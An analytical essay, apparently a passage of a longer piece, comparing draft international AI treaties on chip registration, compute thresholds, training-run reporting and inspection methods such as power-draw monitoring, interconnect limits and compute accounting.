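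The number of chips is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and several countries register more cars than that. The number of sites is harder to manage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about the power needed for 100 H100s. Many of these contain no AI chips, but the estimate also omits smaller sites, which could still exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100s.

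Under the draft, states may not spread AI chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all, and the technical body can tell a state to move its chips into fewer sites. Inspectors must be able to reach each site, and the draft suggests a journey of at most 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. States should also avoid keeping AI chips with unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues compare this to the START treaty, which forbade the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites.

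Under consolidation, a large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, as long as its owner accepted monitoring. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger data centre, where their owners would use them remotely. If the US government needed to take chips from an unwilling owner, Scher and colleagues suggest it could use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

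Inspectors coordinated by the technical body could accompany local officials, check documents and visit transport hubs while the chips were being moved. The technical body could also ask for a record of everyone who handled a shipment. These checks address the risk that someone could cheat by diverting chips between sites.

I think the 120-day deadline is plausible for the register but optimistic for moving the chips. Scher and colleagues expect states to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but concede that centralising the chips could take longer because some states might need to build more space. The draft separately requires chips to stay switched off when nobody can verify their use. That rule could presumably cover chips still waiting for space, but it would be better for Article V to provide for them explicitly.

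### Whether the chips really need to move

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft requires states to consolidate chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation would make inspection easier, because inspectors would check a few large sites rather than thousands of small ones, and would let other governments disable those sites more quickly if a state tried to build superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

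Aguirre hopes to do much of this with features built into the chips. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he describes chips that can connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap cluster size wherever the chips were. A chip could also prove its location by answering a signed message quickly. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a prompt reply shows the chip is within a certain distance. He argues that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version.

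Scher and colleagues are less optimistic about the timing. They adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that would withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. Retrofitting existing chips might then take another one or two years if governments were already tracking them, but the owner of an untracked chip could decline to install the new software. This seems right to me, and it means that Aguirre's approach would also need the register first. Once the mechanisms worked, there would be less reason to keep every small cluster in somebody else's building.

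### Moving a chip, selling it or throwing it away

After the first 120 days, a state that planned to transfer AI chips would have to notify the Coalition Technical Body at least 14 days in advance. The transfer would need the body's approval, and inspectors could watch it. If the chips were crossing a border, both states would coordinate the route and the handover with the technical body. In an emergency, such as a fire, a state could move the chips first and report it as soon as practicable.

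The rule applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", with no minimum number. Under a literal reading, a student selling one second-hand H100 would have to give an international body two weeks' notice. The drafters could limit the rule to chips already on the register, but then someone could assemble an unregistered cluster from many small purchases. Recording small sales without requiring a waiting period might be a reasonable compromise.

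The draft counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed under supervision by an approved method. Without this rule, a state could report that 10,000 chips had burned out and then run them somewhere else. The draft also prohibits salvaging or reselling the parts without permission. Large data centres lose chips regularly, so their operators would probably have to keep failed chips in locked storage until someone could supervise their destruction.

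### How new chips would enter the register

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, states would place the plants that make AI chips under monitoring or close them. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with the firms that produce high-bandwidth memory and the plants that make the main processors. Inspectors would follow the chips from these plants through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. By the time a buyer installed a server, the technical body would know which chips were in it, and the buyer's government would add them to the next update of the register.

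There is some precedent for monitoring chip factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor former missile factories for thirteen years and to weigh or X-ray large vehicles as they left. AI chips are harder to recognise from the outside than missiles, but current ones have distinctive features, including large amounts of fast memory and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could use these features to tell them apart from the phone chips made in some of the same plants.

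The sales rules depend on the buyer and the product. Sales of AI chips between member states would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chip-making machines would not, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry particularly that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. For the same reason, the Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old ones and expand modestly.

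Sales of AI chips to states outside the agreement would be denied by default. Other advanced chips could be sold to those states only if the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The draft defines "advanced" as made with a 28-nanometre process or better, a technology from around 2011, so the rule seems to cover the processor in nearly every modern phone.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to be sufficient for now. If monitoring failed, governments could halt chip production, because it depends on only a handful of plants and suppliers. They add that the fewer chips it takes to exceed a limit, the easier it is to steal enough of them in transit. Three servers, which fit in a van, would exceed MIRI's limit.

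Tracking new chips does not cover the existing ones. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips would matter even if new ones soon outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. One percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count is about 200,000. If each matched an H100, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months.

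### The other drafts

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would have each state "self-report the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware". The treaty does not define "large", but it defines advanced hardware as powerful chips that can be used to build a system above 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 can do that, so the definition excludes few AI chips. The treaty sets no reporting deadline or schedule for updates. The reports would go to "relevant international authorities", which the treaty does not name.

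This vagueness is partly normal for a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also leaves the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues expect that many of their numbers would end up outside the main text. Still, two states could sign Miotti's treaty with completely different ideas of what they had to report, so that one might list ten data centres and the other ten thousand.

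According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and prohibits those above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. These are the speeds of about 100 and 10,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

Aguirre's numbers are ten times higher, but his speed thresholds apply to a running model rather than to the building it runs in. In Keep the Future Human, companies would report the computation used to train and operate any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in speed (about 1,000 H100s), and no model could produce its outputs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). A company with 50,000 H100s could run a hundred unrelated models on 500 chips each and keep them all below the reporting speed. The reports would be quarterly good-faith estimates at first. Later, each output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it.

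Aguirre's conversion also depends on the number format. He equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which would make a B200 ten times as fast as an H100. That is roughly true if the B200 uses 4-bit arithmetic and the H100 uses 16-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 450 B200s.

### How long a cluster below the limit would need

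Scher and colleagues base their times for 16 H100s, a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and on chips that spend half of their theoretical capacity on useful work:

16 chips × (2 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) × 0.50 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

10²² FLOP ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) ≈ 632,000 s ≈ 7.3 days

8-bit arithmetic doubles the theoretical speed, and running at half that speed cancels the gain, so the result is the same as for 16-bit arithmetic at full theoretical speed. No real cluster sustains full speed, but half speed in 8-bit is realistic, so two years is a fair estimate of how long a competent team would need.

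The same assumptions give these times for a cluster at each draft's speed limit:

| Speed limit | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, registration | 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | about 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Aguirre, reporting | about 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
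| *A Narrow Path*, ban | about 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, cap | about 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

For 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of theoretical speed, multiply every time by 2.5.

*A Narrow Path* sets two limits on cluster speed and two matching limits on the total computation used in a training run. A cluster just too slow to need a licence would take 3.2 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the total at which a training run needs one. A cluster just below the prohibited speed would also take 3.2 years to reach the prohibited total of 10²⁷ FLOP. Few developers would wait that long for a model that better algorithms might make obsolete by then.

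Aguirre's limits leave much less time. Hardware running at his maximum speed could reach his training cap of 10²⁷ operations in under four months, an ordinary length for a training project. The speed cap therefore does little to support the training cap, and its purpose is instead to limit how fast a finished model can work. To stop an oversized training run, he would rely on company reports and on chips that stop after a licensed amount of computation.

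The MIRI register works well for enforcing the draft's main ban but poorly for enforcing its other limits. Sixteen unregistered H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, where a run needs approval, in about a week, and 10²³ FLOP, the limit for post-training an older model, in 73 days. Someone could therefore break either rule on hardware that inspectors have no reason to visit. Scher and colleagues presumably accept this because they think one model trained at this scale is unlikely to be dangerous. But for small clusters, the approval rule depends largely on honesty and informers.

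The speed limits also cannot be swapped between drafts. If negotiators combined MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP with the 100-chip limit from *A Narrow Path*, an unlicensed cluster could break the ban in four months. Under the Pause Button paper's ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, clusters of up to 160 H100s could go unregistered and still need two years to break the ban, the same time as under MIRI's draft. A less intrusive register than MIRI's therefore requires either a higher ban threshold or accepting that an unregistered cluster could break the ban sooner.

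### Universities and small firms

MIRI estimates that the limit, 16 H100s, is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. It would therefore affect the academic groups best able to do research without a technology company's help, as well as start-ups that have bought three or four servers.

A lab with 24 H100s would have to put them in a declared facility. It could try to have its own server room declared, but inspectors would then need access to the building, and the technical body might still ask the state to consolidate further. More likely, the lab would move the chips to a commercial data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, because many organisations already rent their computing this way. I mostly agree about daily work, but it would be harder for a lab that studies the hardware itself or has confidential data that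 cannot leave the building.

The lab could not escape the requirement by giving eight chips to another department across town, because the draft forbids splitting a cluster to get under the limit. Yet a neighbouring lab that bought its first 16 H100s after the agreement began could keep them unregistered. The ban on splitting makes sense as a way to stop a company from hiding 10,000 chips in small lots. But if a lab is one server over the limit, selling that server openly would seem harmless, and the draft could make an exception for it.

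Registration would also burden small owners more than large ones. A company with 100,000 chips could leave them in place and hire a few people to handle the register and the inspectors. A small firm might have to move its only servers and wait two weeks for permission to replace one. More small owners would have to register over time, because the limit is fixed while chips get cheaper. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of AI performance falling by about 30 percent a year. If chip prices followed that trend, the cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $120,000 four years later.

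Scher and colleagues also discuss the alternative of registering the largest sites first, then smaller ones. This would postpone most of the trouble for universities and let inspectors practise on sites that are easy to find. The number of large sites is also more manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s, though the estimate is probably an undercount.

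In the meantime, unregistered clusters could still carry out banned training runs. If the register began at 10,000 H100s, a cluster just below that size could exceed MIRI's ban threshold in a little over a day. Lowering the limit to 1,000 would increase this time to 12 days, and lowering it to 100 would increase it to about four months. Registering clusters gradually would therefore do little to protect MIRI's ban until nearly all of them were registered. It would work much better for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach.

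## What must a developer report before and during a permitted training run?

A register of chips shows a government where someone could train a large model, but not what anyone is training. Most of the drafts therefore add duties that apply to the training run itself. Two hypothetical runs show how much these duties differ.

The first run uses 10²³ FLOP. A company with 100 H100s trains a new language model with eight billion parameters, which takes about 12 days if the chips average half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At MIRI's price of $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, the run costs about $100,000. The second run uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 300 times as much, and only some of the drafts would allow it.

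### The smaller run under the MIRI draft

The smaller run uses ten times the compute of the MIRI draft's oversight threshold and a tenth of the compute at which its ban begins. The state must report the run, so the company would give the documents to its own government, which would send them to the Coalition Technical Body. This has to happen before training starts, but the draft sets no notice period, even though it requires a state to announce the transfer of a single chip 14 days ahead.

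Scher and colleagues would have the report include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Anyone who has the code and data can check the estimate. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a network of the usual kind performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. If the company trains on 2.1 trillion tokens, the total is:

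6 × (8 × 10⁹ parameters) × (2.1 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Checking the data is much harder. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 12,000 years to get through that much text. The technical body's staff would have to sample the data or search it with software, and the draft doesn't say how thorough they must be.

The company could keep the data in-house and give the technical body's staff "supervised access", either at the training facility or through a secure system that the body had approved. A log would record what they opened, and safeguards would stop them from making copies. The body could refuse the run if the company did not give them enough access, and it could ask for any other document about the run.

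These rules fit pre-training better than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, so the developer can't submit all of it beforehand. The developer could presumably submit the practice tasks and the program that scores the answers, but the draft should specify this.

Next, two groups of inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on the technical body's approved list. To defend putting officials inside private facilities, Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. But meat inspectors work for the plant's own government, while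 at least one of these two groups would always be foreign.

The same procedure applies to every run above 10²² FLOP, although a run of that size costs only about $10,000. A university group with 16 unregistered H100s could finish one in a week, and officials from two governments would have to visit the building for each run. Their travel might easily cost more than the computation. Letting one visit cover a series of similar runs would save money, but Article IV, which sets these rules, does not provide for it.

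Large runs seldom go exactly to plan. Chips fail, or the model's errors suddenly get worse and the engineers return to an earlier saved copy with different settings. The technical body would therefore approve a set of small changes in advance, and the company would report each one as it happened. Any other change would presumably need new approval. Repeated operations should count towards the total because the chips did perform them, so a developer planning a run close to 10²⁴ FLOP would need to leave some margin for them.

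During a run, the technical body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters). If the monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it thinks they are safe. The draft doesn't define "worrisome". Pausing a whole class could also stop developers whose own models had shown nothing unusual.

The pause power also has a gap, because each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. As written, the United States could cancel a pause on an American company's run, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. The drafters probably did not intend this. The agreement could close the gap by denying a vote to any member with an interest in the run.

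After training, the technical body can ask for the finished model, and Article XIII provides for evaluations of models trained between the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues want these evaluations mainly to detect progress in algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If progress continued at that pace for two years despite the agreement, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would perform roughly as well as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP had at the start. The technical body would then have grounds to lower the limits.

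The body would learn less about deliberate cheating from the evaluations. Someone with a secret training method would risk exposing it by using it in a run whose code two governments would read. Tests of declared models are more likely to pick up progress that nobody had recognised, such as gains from better data.

### The smaller run under the other drafts

Under Miotti's 2023 treaty, the run is a hundred times above the oversight threshold, so the developer would have to demonstrate its safeguards, which might include security requirements and a forecast of the model's dangerous capabilities. The treaty sets no deadline for this and doesn't require anyone to approve the run, though a state could add such a requirement. The duty to demonstrate safeguards also applies to anyone who uses the system, which, read literally, would include a dentist whose website has a chatbot based on this model.

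The treaty also has reporting duties based on danger rather than size. States would set up a hotline between their leaders and a similar channel for civilian developers. Developers would have to share evidence of dangerous AI development, what they learned about dangerous capabilities, and any suspicion that someone was breaking the treaty. If our company found that its small model was unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks, it would have to report this.

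Article IV of the MIRI draft does not require developers to report dangers and relies on the technical body to notice them. A reporting duty would be very easy to add but weak on its own, because it depends on a company recognising a danger and then volunteering information that might end its project.

Three of the remaining drafts, *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's appendix and the Pause Button paper, would not require a report because of the run's size, since they list no reporting threshold below 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* also requires a licence for clusters above a certain speed. The company's 100 chips are just below that limit, but two more H100s would put the cluster over it.

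Aguirre's rules on capabilities could still require registration, but the company would have to decide whether to register when it could only guess what the model would be able to do. Its decision would therefore depend on how cautious it was.

Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the company's duties for this run would depend on the computing threshold negotiators choose. If they chose 10²⁵ FLOP, as the EU did for its systemic-risk category, the company would face no audit.

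### A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The larger run would take 10,000 H100s about five weeks and cost around $30 million at MIRI's price per operation. The MIRI draft, the 2023 treaty and the Pause Button paper all ban it, so a developer would have no ordinary report to file under them. If a state in the MIRI agreement discovered such a run on its territory, it would have to stop the run and inform the technical body.

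*A Narrow Path* would allow the run under a licensing system that has separate licences for training, computing facilities and applications. The developer would need a training licence because the run is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The data centre's owner would need a compute licence because any cluster slow enough to be exempt would take almost ten years to finish the run. A company would need an application licence later if it wanted to build something on the model that increased the model's capabilities.

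These may be three different companies. An AI firm might rent chips from a cloud provider and then sell access to its model to a firm that builds legal software. The regulator would hear about the same training run from both the developer and the owner of the chips. If the developer declared 10²⁵ FLOP but the data centre's records showed enough chip time for three times that amount, somebody would have to explain the difference. A regulator could compare the two reports without visiting the data centre or reading any training data.

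Under Aguirre's appendix, the developer would have to register the run because of its size. If the new model were as general as GPT-4 and could work unsupervised for long periods, it would also need a safety case before deployment. If it also matched human experts, a national authority would have to approve the training in advance.

Aguirre also describes a way to enforce such approvals through the chips. A regulator could license a fixed amount of training, after which the hardware would stop until it received new permission. If each permission covered 10²⁴ FLOP, the run would need thirty, one about every 28 hours, and the regulator could end it in little more than a day by withholding the next permission. An approved run under the MIRI draft, by contrast, continues until somebody orders a pause. This metering is safer if the regulator is slow or distracted, but a lost message or an office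 closed for a holiday could leave 10,000 chips idle. It would also depend on chip security, which Scher and colleagues warn may take years to become strong enough to withstand a determined state.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would have auditors check a company's security as well as its model, so the company could face consequences for badly protected weights even if the model seemed harmless. A report on code and data can miss poor security, which matters because a thief can misuse a model that its developer handles responsibly.

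Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes safety institutes pausing AI as a whole, so bad audit results for one company's model might stop everyone's development. The institutes would probably hesitate to use this power early, when the evidence was still disputed. A power to stop only one run would be easier to use.

### Who receives the reports

| Draft | Where the information goes |
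|---|---|
| MIRI draft | From the developer's own government to the Coalition Technical Body, and from there to the United States and China |
| 2023 treaty | To national authorities; states also report suspected highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council |
| *A Narrow Path* | To a national regulator |
| *Keep the Future Human* | To a US agency at first; national authorities approve the most capable systems |
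| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | To auditors, and to an international network of safety institutes |

Only the MIRI draft requires a developer's files to be shared with a rival government. If an American regulator alone approved American runs, China would have to trust that regulator's word that the runs were legal. Scher and colleagues expect that neither country would accept the other's word, so they let each one see the evidence and judge for itself.

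Aguirre, by contrast, thinks countries must agree internationally on what to prohibit, because a developer can escape a purely local ban by moving. He thinks individual countries can manage much of what remains legal. On this view, a permitted run is mainly the responsibility of the country where it takes place, and other countries need to know only that it stayed below the prohibited level. This division works if permitted runs are not very dangerous. That is less certain for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Aguirre would leave to national authorities, than for one of 10²³ FLOP.

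Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that national rules could include risk assessments, approvals before training and reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A national regulator could then read a company's files while the agency checked the regulator's work. Other governments would learn less about the company, but they would have to trust the agency.

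In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026), the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) contends that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit.

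If both claims are right, the United States and China each need some information about the other's training runs, because neither would hold back for long on the other's promise alone. An independent auditor's finding that a run used 10²³ FLOP and followed the rules might be enough, without code or data, if both sides trusted the auditor. The case for mutual restraint therefore supports international reporting in general more strongly than it supports reports as full as MIRI's.

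### Trade secrets and personal data

Developers could object that the MIRI draft makes them show their most valuable files to competitors' governments. The training data may also be private, such as a hospital group's medical records or a bank's records of customer payments. The drafters, Scher and colleagues, list the possible leak of sensitive information among the proposal's drawbacks in the conference version of their paper.

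Besides supervised access and logs, the draft agreement includes other protections for sensitive information. Article IV forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility. The technical body must maintain strong security, and its division that collects information must protect commercial and state secrets. This rule follows the example of the IAEA, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues.

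But Article X undercuts these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China, without filtering, all the information it receives or generates that bears on compliance. Even if the body's staff agreed to treat a company's document as confidential, both governments could still receive it. Intelligence services often share material on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest this practice as a model for reports on restricted research. A similar condition on training files would conflict with Article X as written.

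Checkpoints are the most serious case because they contain the model's parameters. An eight-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Inspectors are not allowed to take a checkpoint out of the building, but the technical body can ask the state for the same file. Articles IV and X do not exempt checkpoints from sharing, so unless another provision protects them, both governments could obtain the parameters. The simplest fix would be to let the body test checkpoints inside the facility and share only the results.

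A log also cannot stop people from remembering what they read. Even an honest engineer who spends an afternoon reading a rival's code will leave with some useful ideas.

The loss may be smaller than it sounds, though, because the run may use only techniques on the approved list, so the code should contain no revolutionary training method to protect. The company's remaining secrets would mostly be which data sources it chose, how it cleaned them and in what proportions it mixed them.

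Scher and colleagues note that under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights, and had to supply the equipment needed to play back the recordings. If two nuclear rivals could do that, exchanging facts about a language model seems possible. The comparison is limited, though, because training code and data would go a long way towards letting a rival rebuild the model, while measurements from a test flight don't allow a rival to build the missile.

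A shorter report would avoid much of the problem. To check that a run is below the ban threshold, an inspector needs the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the chip records, but doesn't need to read the training text. Inspectors need the full code mainly to check that the developer used only techniques on the approved list. The full data helps show whether the developer produced it by a forbidden method, which would include copying a larger model's answers if that isn't on the list. MIRI itself calls the training thresholds a solid start even without the other restrictions. Negotiators could begin with the shorter report and ask for code later, but until then the technical body would see much less of any progress in algorithms.

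The draft lets sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence sites, limit foreign inspectors' physical access during checks on how chips are used, but Article IV has no such exception. If an American intelligence agency wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, Chinese inspectors would have to be on the premises to approve it. The agency would almost certainly refuse. It could instead train the model somewhere less secret, stay below 10²² FLOP, or lobby for an exemption, which China would then want too.

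### The two-country veto

The power to refuse a run is a broader problem than secrecy. An Indian start-up would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for a $10,000 training run, but India would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The draft lets the Executive Council admit new members, but Article IV has only American and Chinese inspectors approve runs, so a new member would not automatically get inspectors of its own.

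The text sets no deadline for inspectors and no closed list of reasons for refusing. A government could hold up a foreign competitor indefinitely by repeatedly asking for modifications. India could complain through the dispute procedure, which gives the other side 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't resolve the complaint, the Executive Council could take up the case. But the Council acts by consensus, so the country that blocked the run could also block a ruling against itself.

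The United States and China have some protection from each other. If Chinese inspectors began refusing harmless American runs, American inspectors could refuse harmless Chinese runs in return, so both governments would have a reason to stop. India could not retaliate in this way if its own runs were refused.

The agreement needs both powers, which is a good reason to let each verify the other's training runs but a weaker reason to give each an unlimited veto over everyone else's, particularly when the technical body has already examined the code.

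Negotiators could keep the check but remove much of the inspectors' arbitrary power by requiring them to decide within, say, ten days and to refuse only for a stated reason, such as an unapproved technique or a false FLOP estimate. If the two inspectorates disagreed about a run in a third country, the technical body could settle the matter. Washington and Beijing would probably resist this, because each would be relying on an international body to stop a run it considered dangerous.

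## How would inspectors check declared clusters and look for undeclared ones?

An accurate report on one training run doesn't show what other work is going on in the same building, and a state could leave a whole building off its register. Article VII of the MIRI draft covers declared buildings, and Article X sets out most of the means for finding undeclared ones.

Under Article VII, states accept continuous on-site checks of how operators use the chips in every covered cluster. The Coalition Technical Body chooses the methods and can change them. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need several methods at once, because watching a data centre from its perimeter gives only clues about the work inside.

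Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference. Scher and colleagues consider this much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing model for something dangerous. They warn that checking for dangerous use might become impossible if developers built more capable models before the agreement began.

### Inspectors and cameras

Inspectors visiting a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and see which cables connect them. Between visits, cameras can show whether anyone has added, removed or rewired anything, but neither inspections nor cameras can show what a chip is calculating.

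These methods are ready or nearly ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that governments could start counting chips in less than a year and jointly monitor everything entering or leaving a site in less than two. Data centres already have security cameras, though foreign inspectors would probably want to install their own. Nuclear monitoring offers plenty of experience to draw on. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

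Governments could practise verification on chip exports before any agreement exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres and a newer idea where the authorities ask a buyer at short notice to send back a chip. A buyer who can't produce it would have to explain why.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), an essay for AI Frontiers, proposes sending auditors into AI companies. It argues that auditors might find it largely trivial to spot a banned training run, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log the jobs they submit. This approach needs no new technology, but it exposes even more of a company's secrets than the MIRI draft's reports on training runs. It also suits a handful of large developers better than the many small owners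 whom MIRI would put on the register.

### Measuring the power supply

The current a chip draws rises and falls with each training cycle, and an inspector could measure this from outside the chip without seeing any code or data. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed two obstacles: power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody had published false-alarm rates.

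For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned only the current patterns of permitted work (here, an idle chip or a model answering questions) and flagged anything different. It therefore needed no examples of training or of the ways someone might disguise it.

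The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier in 2026, two teams had used labelled examples to teach programs to recognise AI training. According to Kimpson, those programs were right 97 and 98 percent of the time, but detection fell as low as 43 percent against some new disguises. One team recovered most of the lost detection with a second test. Teaching a program to recognise permitted work instead of forbidden work seems better when the operator may be trying to cheat.

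The program depends on good recordings of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the operator does it, so they soon notice the omission. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the program may treat training as normal and fail to sound the alarm later. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing during the recording. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that an inspector could read the code while taking the first measurements and afterwards monitor only the power.

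Kimpson's test also used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of a large chatbot. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The 8.8-hour figure is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could ignore alarms from isolated chips because a large run uses many chips together. This still needs to be tested on a whole data centre.

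### Limiting the connections between chips

The technical body could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Each group processes different data during training and must constantly exchange model updates with the others, but a group can handle user requests on its own during inference.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training, a group would send and receive a two-byte correction for every parameter about every ten seconds. In inference, a group of 72 chips would produce at most about 10,000 tokens per chip each second, at two bytes per token:

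Training: 2 × (671 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes) ÷ 10 s ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes/s

Inference: 72 chips × 10,000 tokens/s × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes/s

Training needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic, so a limit can be very rough and still separate the two.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then built a small prototype from two servers, each with two older NVIDIA chips. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the servers. They found that limiting this traffic to one megabyte a second would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time. The limit also worked against a training method designed to communicate rarely. Image generation peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second in the prototype and video needed less, although Scher and Thiergart had worried that such a limit might allow only text. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for that.

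In the prototype, software on the operator's own servers reported the traffic, and an inspector who suspected the operator of cheating could hardly rely on those reports. Scher and Thiergart would instead install slow network equipment and use cameras and visits to make sure nobody replaced it. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

The harder choice is how many chips to put in each group. Scher and Thiergart give 128 as an example, with fast connections inside the group and slow ones outside. But if those chips are H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, one group alone could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months, enough to break MIRI's ban. The same group would need about 250 years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Groups of 16 would fit the MIRI draft much better, but the largest models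 may not run well on so few chips. If the ban threshold is low, inspectors would therefore need another check in addition to the bandwidth limit.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that bandwidth limits may slow reinforcement learning much less than other training, because a large part of reinforcement learning is inference.

### Declaring the work and repeating some of it

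Operators would also declare what their chips were doing. Inspectors could pick some of these jobs, rerun them in a data centre both sides trusted, and compare the results. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

A lower ban threshold requires stricter accounting of chip time. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's ban, in about 28 hours, or 0.32 percent of a year. To rule out a breach, its operator would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the year's chip time. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site could not reach the threshold within a year, even if its operator accounted for none of that time.

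Inspectors could check accounts this strict without repeating every job. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the probability of catching at least one false record when a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* at random:

Probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

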